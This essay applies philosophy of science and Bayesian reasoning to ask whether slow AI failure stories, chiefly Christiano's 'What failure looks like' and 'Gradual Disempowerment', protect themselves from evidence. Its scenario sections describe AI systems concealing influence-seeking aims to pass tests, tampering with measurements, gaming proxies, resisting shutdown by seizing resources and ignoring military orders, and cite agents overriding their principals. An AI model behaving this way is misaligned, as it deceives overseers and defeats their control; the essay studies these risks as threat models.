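# Self-sealing predictions in slow AI failure scenarios whose early stages resemble ordinary social problems

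## How a prediction can protect itself from evidence

A slow AI failure story describes a future in which people lose control of society to AI systems over years, with no sudden takeover at the start. Firms, agencies and governments hand over work and decisions because the systems do them well, and human influence over those institutions shrinks until nobody can get it back. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) treats such stories as a new class of scenario and contrasts them with older ones in which AI systems seize control quickly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), an attempt to classify the ways AI could do great harm, defines the danger as a build-up of "less severe disruptions" that weaken society until some critical event sets off a catastrophe. The AI researcher Paul Christiano published an early and influential version, *What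 failure looks like*, in 2019.

In Christiano's essay, the forces that first take control away from people look much like corporate lobbying against the public interest. Such lobbying, together with vague public distrust and official figures that improve while the conditions they are meant to measure do not, would describe many countries in many decades. This raises a worry about all stories of this kind. If ordinary trouble is the first sign, then today's ordinary trouble fits the story, and so does the absence of anything stranger, because nothing strange is due yet. If a critic points to ten uneventful years, believers will reply that the story predicts them. Nothing anyone can observe now could count against the story, so its believers would feel equally well supported whether it was true or false.

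A prediction's protection from evidence may come from faulty reasoning, or it may be normal for anyone forecasting a slow process before its effects show. Telling the two apart requires some terms from the philosophy of science and a little arithmetic.

### What a claim rules out

A claim is falsifiable if it rules out some possible observation. "All swans are white" rules out a black swan. The philosopher Karl Popper took openness to refutation as the mark of a scientific theory. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) says that a theory with predictions only about future superintelligent systems, and none about the systems that come before them, is "functionally unfalsifiable". The paper is about a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone, and not about slow failure stories, but the word "functionally" is useful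 for describing those too. A slow AI failure story is falsifiable in the strict sense, because it rules out a distant future in which AI systems do most of the work and people still steer their institutions as well as they ever did. But it seems to rule out nothing that could be observed this year.

Strict falsifiability is also an awkward standard for forecasts. Most forecasters say only that an outcome is likely, and a likely outcome can fail to happen without making the forecast wrong.

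Every theory, however bold, also needs extra premises before it yields a prediction that someone can check. These auxiliary assumptions concern the instruments, the starting conditions and what else is going on. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued early in the twentieth century that physicists can test hypotheses only in groups, and the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the point to all knowledge. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains, a failed prediction shows that something in the group is false, but not which part. Someone who wants to keep the theory can therefore blame an auxiliary assumption instead.

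Sometimes it is right to keep a theory after a failed prediction and give up another assumption instead. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's mechanics predicted, astronomers kept Newton and gave up the assumption that the solar system had only seven planets. Adams and Leverrier calculated where an eighth planet would have to be, and their work led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit also departed from prediction, so astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the Sun. Vulcan does not exist, and the anomaly went unexplained until Einstein's general relativity. The two responses had the same logical form, and nobody could have told by logic alone which was right. Both were still respectable, because each put a planet in a particular part of the sky, where people could look and might find that the new assumption was wrong.

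A slow AI failure scenario yields predictions about next year only when combined with assumptions about how fast institutions adopt AI, which decisions they hand over first, and how soon a misleading statistic does visible harm. If the harm fails to appear, a defender can reply that adoption was slower than expected. That reply could be right, as when astronomers explained oddities in Uranus's orbit by proposing an unseen planet and then found Neptune. It could also be wrong, as when they explained Mercury's orbit by proposing the planet Vulcan, which doesn't exist. Measuring adoption is the way to find out.

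### Self-sealing arguments

A claim, or a way of holding it, is self-sealing if it makes any potential evidence against the claim count as neutral or favourable. For example, someone who replaces an assumption after every failed prediction, and never checks the new one, ends up with a claim that no evidence can refute.

The rhetoric scholar David Zarefsky (2014) describes the self-sealing argument as one whose advocate can reinterpret any apparent challenge as support. He explains that it can arise from people's habit of crediting good outcomes to their own efforts and blaming bad ones on things they cannot control. His example is John Foster Dulles, US Secretary of State in the 1950s, and he traces the habit through Dulles's public statements on the Soviet "peace offensive" after Stalin's death, Soviet efforts at disarmament, and the confrontations that became known as brinkmanship. Anybody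 who favours a hard line could reason this way, taking a concession from the other side as proof that the hard line is working and a refusal as proof of how bad the other side is, and so as another reason for a hard line. Zarefsky objects that such an advocate can hardly evaluate his own conduct and so finds it very difficult to change.

Evidence could count against the proposition "firmness moderates Soviet behaviour", so if there was a seal, it lay in how Dulles interpreted events. Surviving every challenge doesn't prove that a theory is self-sealing, because a true theory should survive them too. According to the University of Idaho's *Self-Sealing Arguments*, people can derive tests that an ordinary theory might fail, but they can't derive such tests from a self-sealing one. An ordinary theory's record in those tests is probably why anyone believes it.

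In *Here be Dragons* (2011), which develops a paper he wrote with Johan Braeckman, the philosopher Maarten Boudry distinguishes two ways a belief system can be made more or less invulnerable to evidence or criticism. An immunizing strategy is an argument that defenders bring in from outside the system, while an epistemic defense mechanism is part of the system's own structure. Astrologers word their horoscopes so loosely that many different events would fit them. Boudry treats this as an immunizing strategy because astrological theory does not require loose wording. Freud's psychoanalysis, by contrast, has a built-in defense. It holds that people repress certain wishes and resist anyone who brings them to light. Critics of psychoanalysis have repressed wishes too, so the theory predicts that they will object, and each objection becomes further support. Boudry finds the same built-in protection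 in conspiracy theories, where evidence against the plot is what a competent plotter would leave behind.

As Boudry admits, the line between an excuse made after a failure and a part of the original theory is not sharp. Parapsychologists whose experiments failed explained that psychic powers are by nature elusive, and nobody has the authority to decide whether the theory had meant that all along.

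The ordinary-looking first stage of a slow AI failure story is a built-in protection against evidence. Christiano included it in his account from the outset, rather than adding it later to explain why nothing had happened. This is in some ways worse than a later patch, because the story is protected from the first day. Still, built-in protection does not make a claim false. If Freud had been right about repression, people would have resisted his theory. Likewise, if humans do lose control through lobbying and bad statistics, the early years of that process will look like ordinary social problems.

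Defenders can also protect a prediction from outside, and two of Boudry's examples apply here. A sign as broad as "distrust" has what he calls multiple endpoints, meaning that so many events would count as a hit that a hit is nearly certain. A defender can also claim that AI is taking control out of human hands, then retreat when challenged to the weaker claim that institutions chase whatever they can measure, which few people would dispute. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named this tactic after the motte and bailey, a medieval defence in which people lived on open land and ran to a stone tower when attackers came.

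### How far an observation should move belief

Most evidence is a matter of degree, which falsifiability can't capture because it is a yes-or-no property. The likelihood ratio measures that degree by dividing the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true by its probability if the hypothesis is false. An observation is discriminating if its ratio is far from 1 in either direction. Such an observation should change a reasonable person's mind, while one with a ratio of 1 should not.

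People tend to forget to ask how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were false. Boudry quotes the philosopher Elliott Sober: "to test a hypothesis requires testing it against alternatives". For a slow loss of control to AI, that means asking both how well lobbying and distrust fit the scenario and how much of them there would be without it.

In an invented example, someone gives a slow AI failure story a probability of 10% before looking at the evidence (the prior). They then observe ordinary social trouble of the kind the story describes. This trouble has a probability of 0.90 if the story is true and 0.85 if it is false, because such trouble is common anyway. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.85, or about 1.06, so the trouble is only weak evidence for the story, even though the story predicted it.

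The overall probability of seeing the trouble adds up the two ways in which it can come about:

0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.09 + 0.765 = 0.855

Of that 0.855, only 0.09 comes from cases where the story is true. So belief after seeing the trouble should be:

0.09 / 0.855 ≈ 10.5%

The trouble fails to appear with probability 1 − 0.855 = 0.145. The part of this that comes from cases where the story is true is 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01. So belief after a calm period should be:

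0.01 / 0.145 ≈ 6.9%

Now weight each result by its probability and add them:

0.855 × 10.53% + 0.145 × 6.90% ≈ 9% + 1% = 10%

The average is the prior again. This is no accident of the figures. Yudkowsky, in his essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, gives the general law: before one looks, the expected value of one's later belief must equal one's present belief. The proof is short. A hypothesis H is true either together with some observation E or without it, so

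P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not-E) × P(not-E)

and the right-hand side is just the average of the two possible later beliefs. Anyone who expected to end up more confident after looking should already be more confident now.

In the example, the trouble raises belief in the story by about half a percentage point, and its absence lowers belief by about three points. The trouble was almost six times as probable as its absence, so the shift it causes has to be about one-sixth as large. People who confidently expect a sign should therefore change their belief very little when they see it.

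A believer might point out that many small shifts can add up. Ten independent observations, each with the ratio in the example, would raise the probability from 10% to about 16%. But lobbying, distrust and misleading statistics are hardly independent. One financial scandal could produce all three in a year, and counting them separately would count the scandal three times.

### Having it both ways

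Yudkowsky's main illustration of how people break this law comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and described their judges' reasoning in 1631. The judges treated an evil life as proof of guilt, but they treated a good life as proof too, since witches try to appear virtuous. Fear in prison was proof, and so was a lack of fear. Each inference is just about tolerable by itself, and anyone who watched a single trial would have heard only one branch of the argument. Spee heard many confessions and saw that every branch led to a finding of guilt. These inferences cannot all be valid, because if a good life makes it more likely that a woman is a witch, a bad life must make it less likely. Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to the claim that a lack of sabotage was evidence of a Japanese-American fifth column, a body of secret enemy supporters. Anyone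 who makes this claim must also accept that actual sabotage would have been evidence against one.

An observation that is equally probable whether a slow AI failure story is true or false supports neither side. If lobbying and distrust would be just as common in a world where people were keeping control of AI, neither believers nor critics of the story can cite them as evidence. A believer who does cite them implies that they are more probable if the story is true, and must then accept that years without them would be evidence against it.

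The same standard applies to critics. The absence of strange events so far counts against a slow failure scenario only to the extent that the scenario made such events likely by now.

A person who sees only observations with a likelihood ratio of 1 should stay at their prior. Barnett and colleagues give an example in their argument against Yudkowsky and Soares. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone. The cookies fit both hypotheses, but poisoning is still implausible because there was so little reason to suspect it in the first place. A slow AI failure story with an ordinary-looking early stage is in a similar position. News reports of ordinary problems such as lobbying barely change the story's probability, so the case for it has to rest on other grounds, such as arguments about what institutions will do when AI systems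 outperform their staff. The reports don't help anyone judge whether those arguments are good.

### Weak evidence and no possible evidence

People can easily confuse having little useful evidence so far with the impossibility of ever getting any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two similar cases. A choice between two theories is transiently underdetermined if the evidence people have now fails to decide it, and permanently underdetermined if all possible evidence would fail to decide it.

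In 1857, Philip Gosse proposed that God had made the Earth with geological evidence of great age already in it, a clear example of the permanent kind. Every rock and fossil is as probable on his hypothesis as on the hypothesis of an old Earth, so further digging cannot distinguish them. By contrast, slow AI failure stories can eventually be tested, because their later stages, in which governments give orders and the automated institutions beneath them do not comply, differ greatly from ordinary politics. Even the early evidence in the worked example was somewhat informative, since unexpected calm would have cut belief by nearly a third.

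Strong evidence of a slow AI failure might arrive only when people can no longer do anything about it. That is a good reason to take precautions while the evidence is still weak, without pretending that it is strong.

### Why early evidence may be weak

Early evidence about a slow process can be weak because the early stage looks like something else, because the process is being actively concealed, or because its effects take time to appear. One scenario can involve all three, but they affect the likelihood ratio differently.

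A look-alike early stage is a first phase that would look much the same whether or not the predicted process was under way. Its signs are easy to see, but they can't settle the question because something else produces them too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an everyday parallel. If children who play violent video games are more aggressive in the playground, the games may cause the aggression, aggressive children may seek out the games, or bullying may cause both. More data showing the same correlation will not help. Researchers need a different kind of observation, such as a comparison of similar children assigned to different games. Likewise, a hundred more reports of lobbying would add little in the AI case, but a comparison between agencies that had handed decisions to AI systems and similar agencies that had not might add a good deal.

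Active concealment is hiding by an agent that does not want to be found. *What failure looks like* describes some of this alongside a stage that resembles ordinary social problems. AI systems that seek influence would at first gain it by being useful and "looking as innocuous as possible". Evidence that would distinguish this scenario from ordinary problems may exist, but the systems are working to keep it from being seen, and a harder search can prompt better hiding. Palomar College's *Canceling Hypotheses (Conspiracy Theory)*, a teaching text on fallacies, accepts that evidence does go missing. Grave-robbers destroyed much of what ancient civilizations left, erosion thinned the fossil record, and Nixon's staff hid evidence of the Watergate break-in. But in each case, people had other evidence that explained why it was missing. Explaining a lack of signs by concealment adds a second claim,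 which needs its own support. The story and the concealment together also cannot be more probable than the story alone.

Latency is the time between the start of a process and its first recognisable sign. During that time there is no sign to observe, even if nobody is hiding anything and no other process produces similar signs. Latency differs from those other obstacles because the absence of signs becomes stronger evidence against the process as time passes. Suppose again a prior of 10%, and suppose that the process, if it is real, has a 2% chance of producing a sign within one year and a 50% chance within ten, with no false alarms. After one year without a sign, the probability that the process is real should fall only to 9.8%. After ten years, it should fall to about 5.3%.

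This works only if the forecaster commits to the latency beforehand. A forecaster who extends it whenever signs still haven't appeared can stay at 10% forever. The latency then plays the same role as Freud's "quantitative factor", the amount of libido that supposedly determined which people with the same repressed wishes fell ill. Freud admitted that he could not measure this amount and could only postulate it after the illness had appeared.

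## Christiano's 2019 account of slow AI failure

Christiano posted *What failure looks like* in March 2019 on LessWrong, an online forum with many readers who worry about AI. The post describes a catastrophe in two parts. In the first, which he called a whimper, people lose control of society because machines are so good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure. In the second, which he called a bang, AI systems that seek influence gain enough of it to cause a sudden collapse. He offered this account as an alternative to the stock picture of AI catastrophe, which he thought was probably wrong, in which a malicious system surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone.

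Both parts describe what Christiano expects if people fail at intent alignment, which means building AI systems that try to do what people want. He also assumed that AI spreads fairly widely before any one system could take over from inside a laboratory. In the comments under *What failure looks like*, he added that his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. A good outcome would therefore refute him only if people had plainly failed at alignment, put AI in charge of most things anyway, and kept control.

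### Goals that are easy to measure

Anyone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work. It is harder to help Bob figure out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. Trial and error is not enough for this, and the helper also has to understand why the help would lead to a good outcome. Machine learning lets people run trial and error on an enormous scale, so Christiano expects it to strengthen institutions' existing bias towards goals they can measure.

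People will try to harness this power by choosing proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what they care about. A police force that wants safety might set its systems to reduce complaints and raise the public's reported sense of security. These proxies work at first because preventing crime improves both measures. But hiding police failures, suppressing complaints and coercing citizens can improve them too, and Christiano thinks that powerful optimization will eventually lead to these methods. He expects companies to go from serving customers to manipulating them and capturing regulators. When investors try to do some good with their profits, their advisers will manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded.

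For a while, people notice these problems and repair them with better proxies and new restrictions. As the whole system becomes more complex, the repairs become too hard for people to work out by reasoning, so they use trial and error for those too, guided by another proxy. Eventually, millions of systems pursuing simple goals work against any large repair.

### Systems that seek influence

Training searches through many ways for a system to behave and keeps whatever scores well. Christiano worries that a system that wanted influence would score well, because doing its job is a good way to get influence. In a later comment he gave the example of a system that wants paperclips in the very long run. It could reason that a good training score will help it get them, and training would then select it because it scored well.

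Christiano didn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. Influence is useful for many different goals, which suggests that such systems could be common. But training changes systems gradually, so it might produce one with roughly the right goal before any system is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence.

Early on, influence-seeking systems gain influence by providing useful services and sensible policy advice. Occasionally one fails badly. For example, an automated company might disappear with the money, or a law enforcement system might start seizing resources when people try to shut it down. People deal with these cases one by one, while society comes to depend on automation so heavily that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together. At that point, the systems have more to gain from a catastrophe than from good behaviour, and a war or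 cyberattack could set off a cascade of failures. Or there might be no visible disaster, and military leaders might give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it.

### Five claims that shield the story

No critic appears to have made the self-sealing charge against Christiano's essay by name. Barnett and colleagues made it against Yudkowsky and Soares. This section therefore reconstructs the charge from five claims Christiano made about what people would or wouldn't notice.

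Christiano writes that in "the short term" the forces taking control away from people "do not look so different" from corporate lobbying. He doesn't say how long the short term is. An observer would see such lobbying in the early years whether the story was true or false. The resemblance ends once a company's owners can't stop its systems from lobbying, because ordinary lobbyists have human clients who can call them off.

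Christiano also wrote that there may be no point at which a consensus recognises that things have gone wrong. If he is right, populist movements will push for badly aimed reforms while intellectuals argue about whether AI-run institutions are worse than shareholders or corrupt officials. People would have similar arguments in a world where nothing was wrong. This is mostly resemblance again, with some latency, since recognition lags behind the damage. *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) gives a reason to expect the argument to be lopsided, because people who think all is well will have plenty of figures to cite, while people who disagree may have only a vague sense that life could be better. Christiano's claim about consensus still protects his story from counterevidence less than it seems to, because a few careful researchers could have strong evidence of failure while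 everyone else was still arguing. If even they found no signs, the lack of consensus wouldn't explain why.

The claim about warning shots is harder to test. A warning shot is a visible but survivable failure that alerts people to a larger danger. Christiano thought that people might not respond to the risk until they saw a clear warning shot, and that if they were good at fixing small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one. An observer would then see only small failures and successful repairs, just as they would if the repairs had solved the problem. This obstacle is closest to latency, because successful repairs can remove every sign that would otherwise appear before the catastrophe.

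This claim is legitimate only if the believer accepts what follows from it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives the story a 10% probability. They think a medium-sized failure has a 40% chance over some period if the story is true and a 10% chance if it is false. Seeing one should raise their belief to about 31%, and not seeing one should lower it to about 7%. If they instead hold that good repairs would keep the chance at 10% even if the story is true, then not seeing a failure would not lower their belief, but they also could not cite one as support.

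In Christiano's account, influence-seeking systems seem innocuous early on because they actively conceal their aims. An observer would therefore see helpful, well-behaved systems whether the account is true or false. Passing a test of good behaviour is weak evidence of good aims, because an influence-seeker would try to pass it too. Christiano warned that careless testing could make things worse by selecting for systems that are good at seeming nice. The resemblance to lobbying fades by itself, but the concealment can last until the systems no longer need to hide. The evidence would then be clear, but it would probably come too late to use.

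The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out in the comments that this is close to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well until it is strong enough to stop behaving well. Ben Garfinkel, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, objected to such arguments in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). If progress is gradual and millions of systems are in use, some of them should try to deceive people before they are any good at it, as children often do, and people should catch them. Garfinkel also mentioned a robotic gripper that had appeared to grip an object without really doing so. His objection is especially strong against Christiano, who expects gradual progress and wide deployment and so can't easily explain a complete absence of failed deceptions.

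The most troublesome claim is that apparent prosperity is one of the things AI systems will be optimizing. If the story is true, incomes, reported safety and life satisfaction will all look good. They would probably look good if it were false too, because useful technology makes people richer. Christiano's story goes beyond this resemblance, because the systems also tamper with the measurements. They could do so without aiming to hide the loss of human control. A police system might hide crimes only because hidden crimes don't count against it, and the effect on an outside observer would be the same as deliberate concealment.

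Nothing would necessarily end this protection from refutation. More capable systems would produce better figures, so the official evidence could become more reassuring as the situation worsened. In a reply to the researcher Carl Shulman, Christiano imagined people training AI to produce outcomes that look acceptable on video. He thought the videos would still look fine after things had gone badly wrong, and that understanding the problem would require facts "beyond human comprehension". If so, human observers would be much like someone looking for fossils that could refute Gosse. But Christiano also said that most plausible ways of corrupting sensors would involve intermediate stages, with hints that a weaker AI could recognise. People might therefore be able to detect corrupted indicators early, if someone builds the checks before they are needed.

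Believers can also misuse the claim by dismissing good figures as optimized appearances and then citing bad figures as proof that proxies no longer track what they were meant to measure. Good and bad figures would then both count as confirmation, as in the reasoning of the witch trials. They can avoid this by saying beforehand which figures the systems are optimizing. If those figures get worse, that counts somewhat against Christiano, because he expects powerful systems to hit their targets. If independent measures get worse while the targeted ones improve, that counts in his favour.

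### How long the ambiguous period might last

The slow part of the story may be short. Shulman argued in the comments that the intermediate stages were unstable. If people had fairly well-aligned AI, they would use it to improve alignment and undo the damage, and if they had lost the power to do that, they would soon lose nearly everything. Christiano partly agreed. He expected potentially catastrophic AI to arrive only shortly before a period of extremely fast technological change. He thought about a year might pass between things going badly wrong and an open robot takeover, and he admitted that his whimper ending was misleading about the timing.

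This makes the story easier to test, because the ambiguity can't go on for generations once AI systems run most institutions. But quiet years before then are hardly evidence, and a year is not much time to collect evidence, let alone act on it. Clarke describes a similar difficulty with warning shots. The first one may be fatal if change is too fast, and people may see none or ignore the ones they see if it is too slow.

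### What Christiano commits himself to

Despite the five shields, Christiano's story rules out a good deal, because its events happen in a particular order. AI systems spread through the economy, the proxies work for a while, people repair the ones that fail, and then the repairs stop working. Society becomes unable to recover from a general failure of automation only after that. A single system that seized control while people still did most of the work would fit the stereotype Christiano rejected, although he allowed that very fast progress would bring his expectations closer to it.

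He also predicts that the gap between what institutions measure and what people want from them will widen as AI systems take over more of the work. Researchers can sometimes observe such a gap. Clarke gives the example of CompStat, a system that US police departments use to track crime and police activity and that affects officers' pay and promotion. One year, New York's reported crime rate was down 80%, but officers said in interviews that crime had fallen by only about 40%. Human institutions produced that gap without AI, so a single gap of this kind is weak evidence for Christiano's story. If such gaps stayed the same size or shrank as AI systems took over more of the work, that would be evidence against it.

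Researchers may find it harder to detect such gaps when AI systems do the work. Clarke suggested that people who tamper with measurements tend to get caught, as eventually happened with CompStat, whereas machine learning systems are hard to interpret. The AI researcher Rohin Shah replied that these systems are much easier to interpret than humans, so replacing people one at a time shouldn't make things worse. Another commenter pointed out that an editor can at least explain why an article is on the front page, while it is hard to get such an explanation from Facebook's algorithm. How interpretable these systems are determines whether outsiders could still discover that a figure was false, which matters for testing the story.

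The prediction that repairs will fail may be the most useful, because people can record repairs. Donald Hobson, commenting on *What failure looks like*, imagined an AI system that reduces reported crime by making the report forms longer. People would quickly notice and patch this, and he thought the same thing would happen many times before the system found a trick nobody noticed. Hobson took this as grounds for optimism. His example also suggests what to record, such as how long each trick goes unnoticed, how long each patch lasts, and whether people could have written it without help from AI. Christiano's story implies that all of these should get worse over time.

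The essay gives no numbers or dates for any of this. When LessWrong users reviewed posts from 2019, Shah nominated it and found its stories compelling, but agreed with earlier commenters that it was "light on concrete details". Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, went back to it for examples of influence-seeking systems and found it "all very vague". He complained that the passage on cascading failures didn't constrain his expectations about what the systems would be doing, or distinguish shocks that society could recover from and those it couldn't. He asked whether AI systems would need to control the military or whether controlling basic infrastructure would be enough. As a result, he lowered his credence in the scenario. That seems fair, since comparing the story with events has added little support for it, but vagueness alone justifies only low confidence in the details, not the conclusion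 that the general danger is unreal.

### Old trouble or new trouble

Two readers noticed that the problems Christiano described resemble ordinary ones, but they drew different conclusions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether Christiano was describing a future catastrophe or just current events, and thought much of the first part of the account had been happening for some time. Tobias Baumann called the problems "perennial issues" that advanced AI might make better or worse.

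Christiano replied to Baumann that machine learning favours goals with measurable results, because it mostly means trying many things and doing more of what works, or predicting what will work and doing that. He agreed that AI needn't be like this in general. People can therefore test his premise without waiting for society to change. If AI systems became as good at helping Bob think about his vote as at persuading him, the "whimper" failure would lose its main cause.

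*Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a 2019 LessWrong post, comes closest to charging that Christiano's prediction is self-sealing. It objects that there was no particular evidence of the first part of his account by the end of the 2010s, although companies had already deployed a lot of machine learning, and asks how capable AI would have to be before the evidence should appear. The post also argues that people usually notice when a new method is solving the wrong problem and stop using it there. Its example is George Dantzig, who invented an efficient method for solving linear optimization problems in the late 1940s and tried it on his own diet. The first solution included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next solution included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he gave up and chose a common-sense diet.

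One commenter replied that Christiano's story applies only when AI is responsible for a very large share of the economy, perhaps more than 90%. This is a good answer to when evidence is due, because it gives a measurable threshold. The same commenter argued that worries about biased algorithms were already evidence for the story, since nobody can measure fairness. This argument is weaker because people would worry about biased algorithms even if they were going to keep control of AI, so these worries have a likelihood ratio close to 1. Another commenter objected that Dantzig could ignore a silly recommendation, whereas systems that act by themselves can do harm before anyone notices. If that is the important difference, the relevant precedents are cases in which people let software act without checking each decision.

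### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that Christiano was describing a kind of problem economists already know well. Someone who delegates work (the principal) can't see everything that the person doing it (the agent) knows and does. The agent can use this to earn more than the job would otherwise pay, an extra that economists call an agency rent, while the principal gets less of what they wanted. Hanson took Christiano to mean that these losses would grow so much with more capable AI that people would end up far worse off than if they had never delegated.

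Hanson found no support for this in the research. He thought it plausible that losses grow roughly in proportion to activity, so that people who delegate twice as much lose about twice as much and still come out ahead. Economists usually model agents as perfectly rational, and therefore as smart as possible, yet the rents in those models are typically modest. He asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch who needs advisers. It is far from obvious that the child would do worse with smarter ones. Hanson argued that anyone who thinks AI is a special case has to show why.

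Hanson's objection helps with testing because it provides predictions for the case where Christiano is wrong. According to the research on agency, losses should be larger where agents can hide what they know and do, where results are noisy, and where agents can easily coordinate. Losses should also grow roughly in step with the amount of work people delegate. If they grew much faster than that as AI systems became more capable, that would be evidence against Hanson's objection.

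A comment under Hanson's post reports an experiment by S. Phelps and R. Ranson (2023) in which agents based on the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principals' objectives in a simple online shopping task. Hanson and Christiano would both expect some conflict of this kind, so the result doesn't favour either of them. Measuring how large the losses are, and how they change with capability, would be more informative.

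When Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson asked Christiano whether his scenario needed extremely high agency rents, he said it didn't (*What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, 2020). He said ordinary rents would make AI systems collectively richer, which would give people a competitor they didn't have before. People would probably be better off in absolute terms, unless there was a conflict, but would have a smaller share of influence over the future. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans richer in absolute terms but could leave them worse off if the two countries fought.

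This answer means that Hanson's test can no longer refute the story, because modest losses and rising wealth now fit it too. It also weakens a point that Carlier and Davidson credit to Garfinkel, that people have relied on more and more proxies since the industrial revolution while life has kept improving. The answer looks more like a clarification than a retreat to a safer claim, because the original essay already described human values ending up as one force among many. Still, Carlier and Davidson thought Hanson's reading was reasonable, given phrases such as people getting richer "for a while". Under the clarified account, Christiano no longer has to predict that human welfare will fall before any conflict begins.

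In exchange, he has to predict that AI systems will hold a growing share of wealth and influence. Carlier and Davidson argue that these systems would get rich through agency rents, so if the rents are tiny, people shouldn't expect AI to gain much influence this way. Rents should be higher for tasks that are complex and hard to monitor, but competition between systems that are easy to copy should reduce them. Existing models don't show which effect will be larger, because they rarely include a principal who is less capable than the agent. After an extensive search, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers that did. Owners also switch some AI systems off after each run, which limits how much those systems could save.

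Clarke's comparison with the colonisation of New Zealand shows why the share may be better to watch than the level. Trade with the British at first made the Māori richer, and about 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing that it would bring more settlers. Māori wealth in those early years gave little cause for worry. Land ownership would have been a better warning sign, since in 1848 alone the British bought more than 30% of the country for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money.

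## The 2025 argument that people gradually lose power to AI

Christiano's story starts with AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of society even if each system did roughly what its developer wanted. The systems don't have to seek power or work together against anyone, so nobody can explain missing evidence by saying the systems are hiding it. But Kulveit and colleagues also expect life to get better before it gets worse, so the early years would look good as well as ordinary.

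### Why institutions serve people

Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they need people. Firms need workers, governments need taxpayers and officials who will carry out orders, and cultures need people to create ideas and pass them on. An institution that treated people badly enough would lose the labour and cooperation it runs on. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

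AI could remove the need that firms and governments have for people. If machines became cheaper and better than people at most work, firms that kept human staff would lose business to firms that didn't. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Losing influence in one area would also make it harder to resist losing it in another. Voters might try to use the state to protect jobs, but companies that profit from replacing workers would spend some of their growing wealth on influencing the government and public opinion. "Gradual Disempowerment" argues that people could lose their influence permanently and might even die out, since people need a lot of resources to flourish.

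Researchers can already check part of this argument. *Gradual Disempowerment* discusses rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens' work. If governments serve citizens because they need citizens' labour, rentier states should serve their citizens worse than similar states that depend on taxpayers. Comparing the two could support or weaken that premise, but it couldn't show that AI will put every government in the position of a rentier state.

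The paper anticipates the question of why people wouldn't notice the problem and stop it. It answers mostly by pointing to these pressures, which could prevent people from acting on what they know. People might therefore lose control even if they have good evidence of the problem.

### An early stage that looks good

In Christiano's account, official figures look good partly because AI systems tamper with them. Kulveit and colleagues expect much of the early improvement to be real. They describe growth and "apparent prosperity, potentially masking" the loss of human influence, and they allow for lower crime and a flourishing human culture. One of their charts shows wages rising at first and collapsing later, so an auditor who checked the wage figures during the rise would find nothing wrong with them.

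Someone who believes the argument could cite rising wages as the first phase of people losing power to AI and falling wages as the second. They could also take less crime as a sign that automated policing works, and more crime as a sign that institutions no longer care about people. Anyone who became more confident after every such report would be making the same mistake as the judges in the witch trials, who counted opposite findings as evidence of guilt.

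Still, one can consistently predict that wages will rise and then fall. A doctor who says that a fever will climb for three days and then break can count both events as successes, because she said when each would happen. Kulveit and colleagues could do the same without naming a year, for instance by predicting that wages will start to fall once AI can do a certain share of the tasks people now earn a living from. Wages that kept rising long after that point would count against this prediction, and so would a collapse long before it, since something else would have to be the cause.

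Without such a threshold, the good news is little evidence for or against the argument, because many people who reject the argument also expect AI to make people richer for a while.

### Measures without a baseline

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) acknowledges that people lack external reference points for judging how well many of the systems it warns about serve human interests. The economist Tyler Cowen raised the same difficulty more sharply in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), asking, "When were humans ever in control to begin with?" If nobody can say how much influence people have today, it will be hard to show that they have less in ten years.

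This is a serious problem, but an inaccurate measure can still be useful. Bathroom scales that read five kilos too heavy still show whether someone is gaining weight. Similarly, an inaccurate measure of human influence could show whether that influence is changing, as long as researchers kept using the same measure and it tracked influence rather than something else.

Cowen also objected that the paper gives no real argument that a critical mass of AI systems would collude against humans. This misses the point, since the process the paper describes needs no coordination. His own forecast is more useful as a rival, because future measurements could support one forecast over the other. He expects decentralised AI, lasting checks and balances, and plenty of human ownership.

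Kulveit and colleagues propose several measures:

| Area | What to track |
|---|---|
| Economy | labour's share of income, AI's share of output, major company decisions that AI makes, AI spending without supervision |
| Culture | the share of popular content that AI creates, the extent of people's relationships with AI |
| Politics | the complexity of laws, as a proxy for whether people can understand them, and AI's role in courts, policy and security |

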